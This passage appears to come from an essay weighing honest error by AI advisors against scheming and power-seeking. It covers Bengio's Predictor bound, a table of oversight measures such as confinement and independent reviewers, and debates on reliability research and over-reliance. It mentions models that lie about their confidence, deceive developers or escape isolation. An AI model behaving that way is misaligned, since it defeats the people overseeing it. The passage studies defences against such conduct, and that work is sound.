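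The guardrail would probably not help, because it relies on the same Predictor. If the Predictor predicts that the grid is safe, it will also predict that telling people so is harmless.

Bengio and colleagues put honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power outside the scope of their safety argument. Their theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

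R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among those that fit the training target about equally well before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The argument that R is tiny depends on the harm requiring many coordinated errors. In one illustration, harm occurs only if a chatbot's guardrail misjudges 100 conversational turns for each of 100 users, or 10,000 turns in all. If 1% of Predictors would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000. For a disaster that needs only one wrong answer, the same rough calculation gives 1%, which is ten times the limit for a loss 1,000 times the gain.

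The design would therefore help against scheming and overselling, but institutions would need the same safeguards against honest error. They might need more later. Bengio told Wiblin that the next step is to turn the predictor into an agent by asking it which actions would achieve a goal. A wrong prediction could then lead to a wrong action without a person first deciding whether to accept the prediction.

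### What would gain priority

If bad advice deserves more attention, researchers should first study how often models from different developers make the same mistake on hard questions. Nobody knows this rate, and it determines how much a second model's opinion is worth. Researchers could also plant errors in long reports to see which reviewers find them, and compare the work of government analysts with and without AI. Governments could require records and a named verifier whenever AI advice supports an action that is hard to reverse. They could also set up confidential reporting of mistakes, like the system NASA began running for aviation in 1976.

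Some of this would take people and money from work on confinement and scheming. How much to move depends on how much harm one more researcher would prevent in each area, which may be greater for the smaller danger. Suppose power-seeking is expected to do twice as much harm as bad advice. If another researcher would cut the harm from power-seeking by 0.1% but the harm from bad advice by 0.3%, that person would prevent more harm by working on bad advice. Nobody has good estimates of these figures. Current safety rules neglect honest error, which suggests that early work on it could bring large gains, but that does not justify removing safeguards against AI systems that have escaped their isolation.

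The two aims can conflict. For example, consulting models from three companies exposes secrets to three sets of systems. But several measures serve both aims.

| Measure | Effect on wrong advice | Effect on power-seeking | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of advice and its use | People can score it later | Investigators can trace sabotage | Secrecy and storage |
| Gradual deployment | Errors appear while they are small | A new system controls less at first | Lost time |
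| Independent reviewers | They catch errors the advisor's developers share | One system has to deceive more people | Wider access to sensitive material |
| Research on calibration | People learn which answers to doubt | Small, since a scheming model can lie about its confidence | Researchers' time |
| Confinement | Small once people accept an answer | Large | A less informed advisor |

The first three are the easiest to justify, because they are worth having whichever danger proves larger. In the interview with Wiblin, Bengio asks AI companies not to let an untrusted AI system design the next one, and this rule is worth having in either case too. His reason is that the system may be deceiving its developers, but an honest system that is mistaken about alignment would also be dangerous in that position.

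### Does reliability research speed up dangerous AI?

An AI that reasons more reliably is also better at building stronger AI, and commenters on Demski's *Anti-Slop Interventions?* mainly disagreed about how much this matters. One imagined research that brought useful safety abilities forward by three days and dangerous abilities by one. Another thought the ratio was nearer one to one, because reliability research would improve AI's ability to form correct, coherent ideas about complicated subjects, and the lack of that ability is the main obstacle to a dangerous superintelligence. On that view, the research only makes everything happen sooner, and safety researchers might as well wait, since AI companies will have to make AI reliable anyway.

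Demski agreed that the research would probably speed up AI in general, but thought it also mattered how abruptly a model's performance drops. Current models can be excellent on tasks people know how to test and suddenly much worse just beyond them, which catches people out because they assume the good performance continues. A more reliable model would get worse gradually and be better at recognising its own limits. Demski compared AI development to a reckless teenager who keeps running near a cliff, and the research to magic shoes that would make the teenager faster but also quicker to notice the edge. Demski thought that whether to hand over the shoes was a hard choice, and admitted that doing so would be wrong in some possible futures.

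The objection is strong against general improvements in reasoning, especially if a developer would use the extra ability to move faster. It is much weaker against most of the measures discussed here, such as keeping records, staging a deployment or naming a verifier, because these don't make a model more capable. Teaching a model to decline questions is an intermediate case because it makes the model more useful without necessarily helping it solve harder problems. Institutions can therefore start with the measures that don't raise this problem, and researchers can judge the rest case by case.

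### Do safer advisors invite worse failures?

People may rely so heavily on a more dependable advisor that its eventual failure is far worse. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne make a related argument about AI in general in *AI Safety*. They assume that a serious failure will happen sooner or later, and that it will do more damage if AI has become more powerful by then. If so, safeguards make the failure worse by postponing it. They compare this to a climber who is certain to fall and who, by using chalk, gets higher first and so falls further.

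Their argument is about how powerful AI is when it first fails, but similar reasoning applies to relying on AI. Air France Flight 447 shows how reliance on automation can lead to disaster. In 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot switched off. The pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, lost control, and all 228 people on board died. Experiments also suggest that people miss a larger share of a system's errors when it is usually right.

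When applied to advice, the argument is weak because it focuses on the first failure. Suppose an advisor becomes ten times less likely to make a serious error, but people rely on it so much more that each error does five times the harm. The first error will be worse, but the expected harm per year is halved. If each error did twenty times the harm, the expected harm would double. Aviation has so far done well by this measure, since far fewer people die in airliner crashes each year than in the early 1970s, although many more people fly. The comparison fails if a single error could do harm that nobody can recover from, because no later improvement would make up for it.

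Cappelen and colleagues accept that their argument doesn't apply to every precaution, such as maintenance checks on aircraft. They also concede that handholds fixed to the rock could be worth adding even if they let a climber go higher, since the climber could grab them during a fall. They doubt that similar measures could contain a very powerful AI, partly because the people operating them are fallible. That doubt is reasonable for a superintelligence, but AI advisors make minor errors every day, so institutions have many chances to learn before a major one.

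The objection is a good reason to limit reliance on the advisor as well as its errors. Operators can keep their old control rooms open and practise working without the advisor. Managers can insert known mistakes into its reports to keep reviewers alert, just as airport security services add images of weapons to X-rays of luggage. An institution that improved its advisor and then cut its reviewers, removed its fallbacks and took larger irreversible steps could well be in more danger than before.
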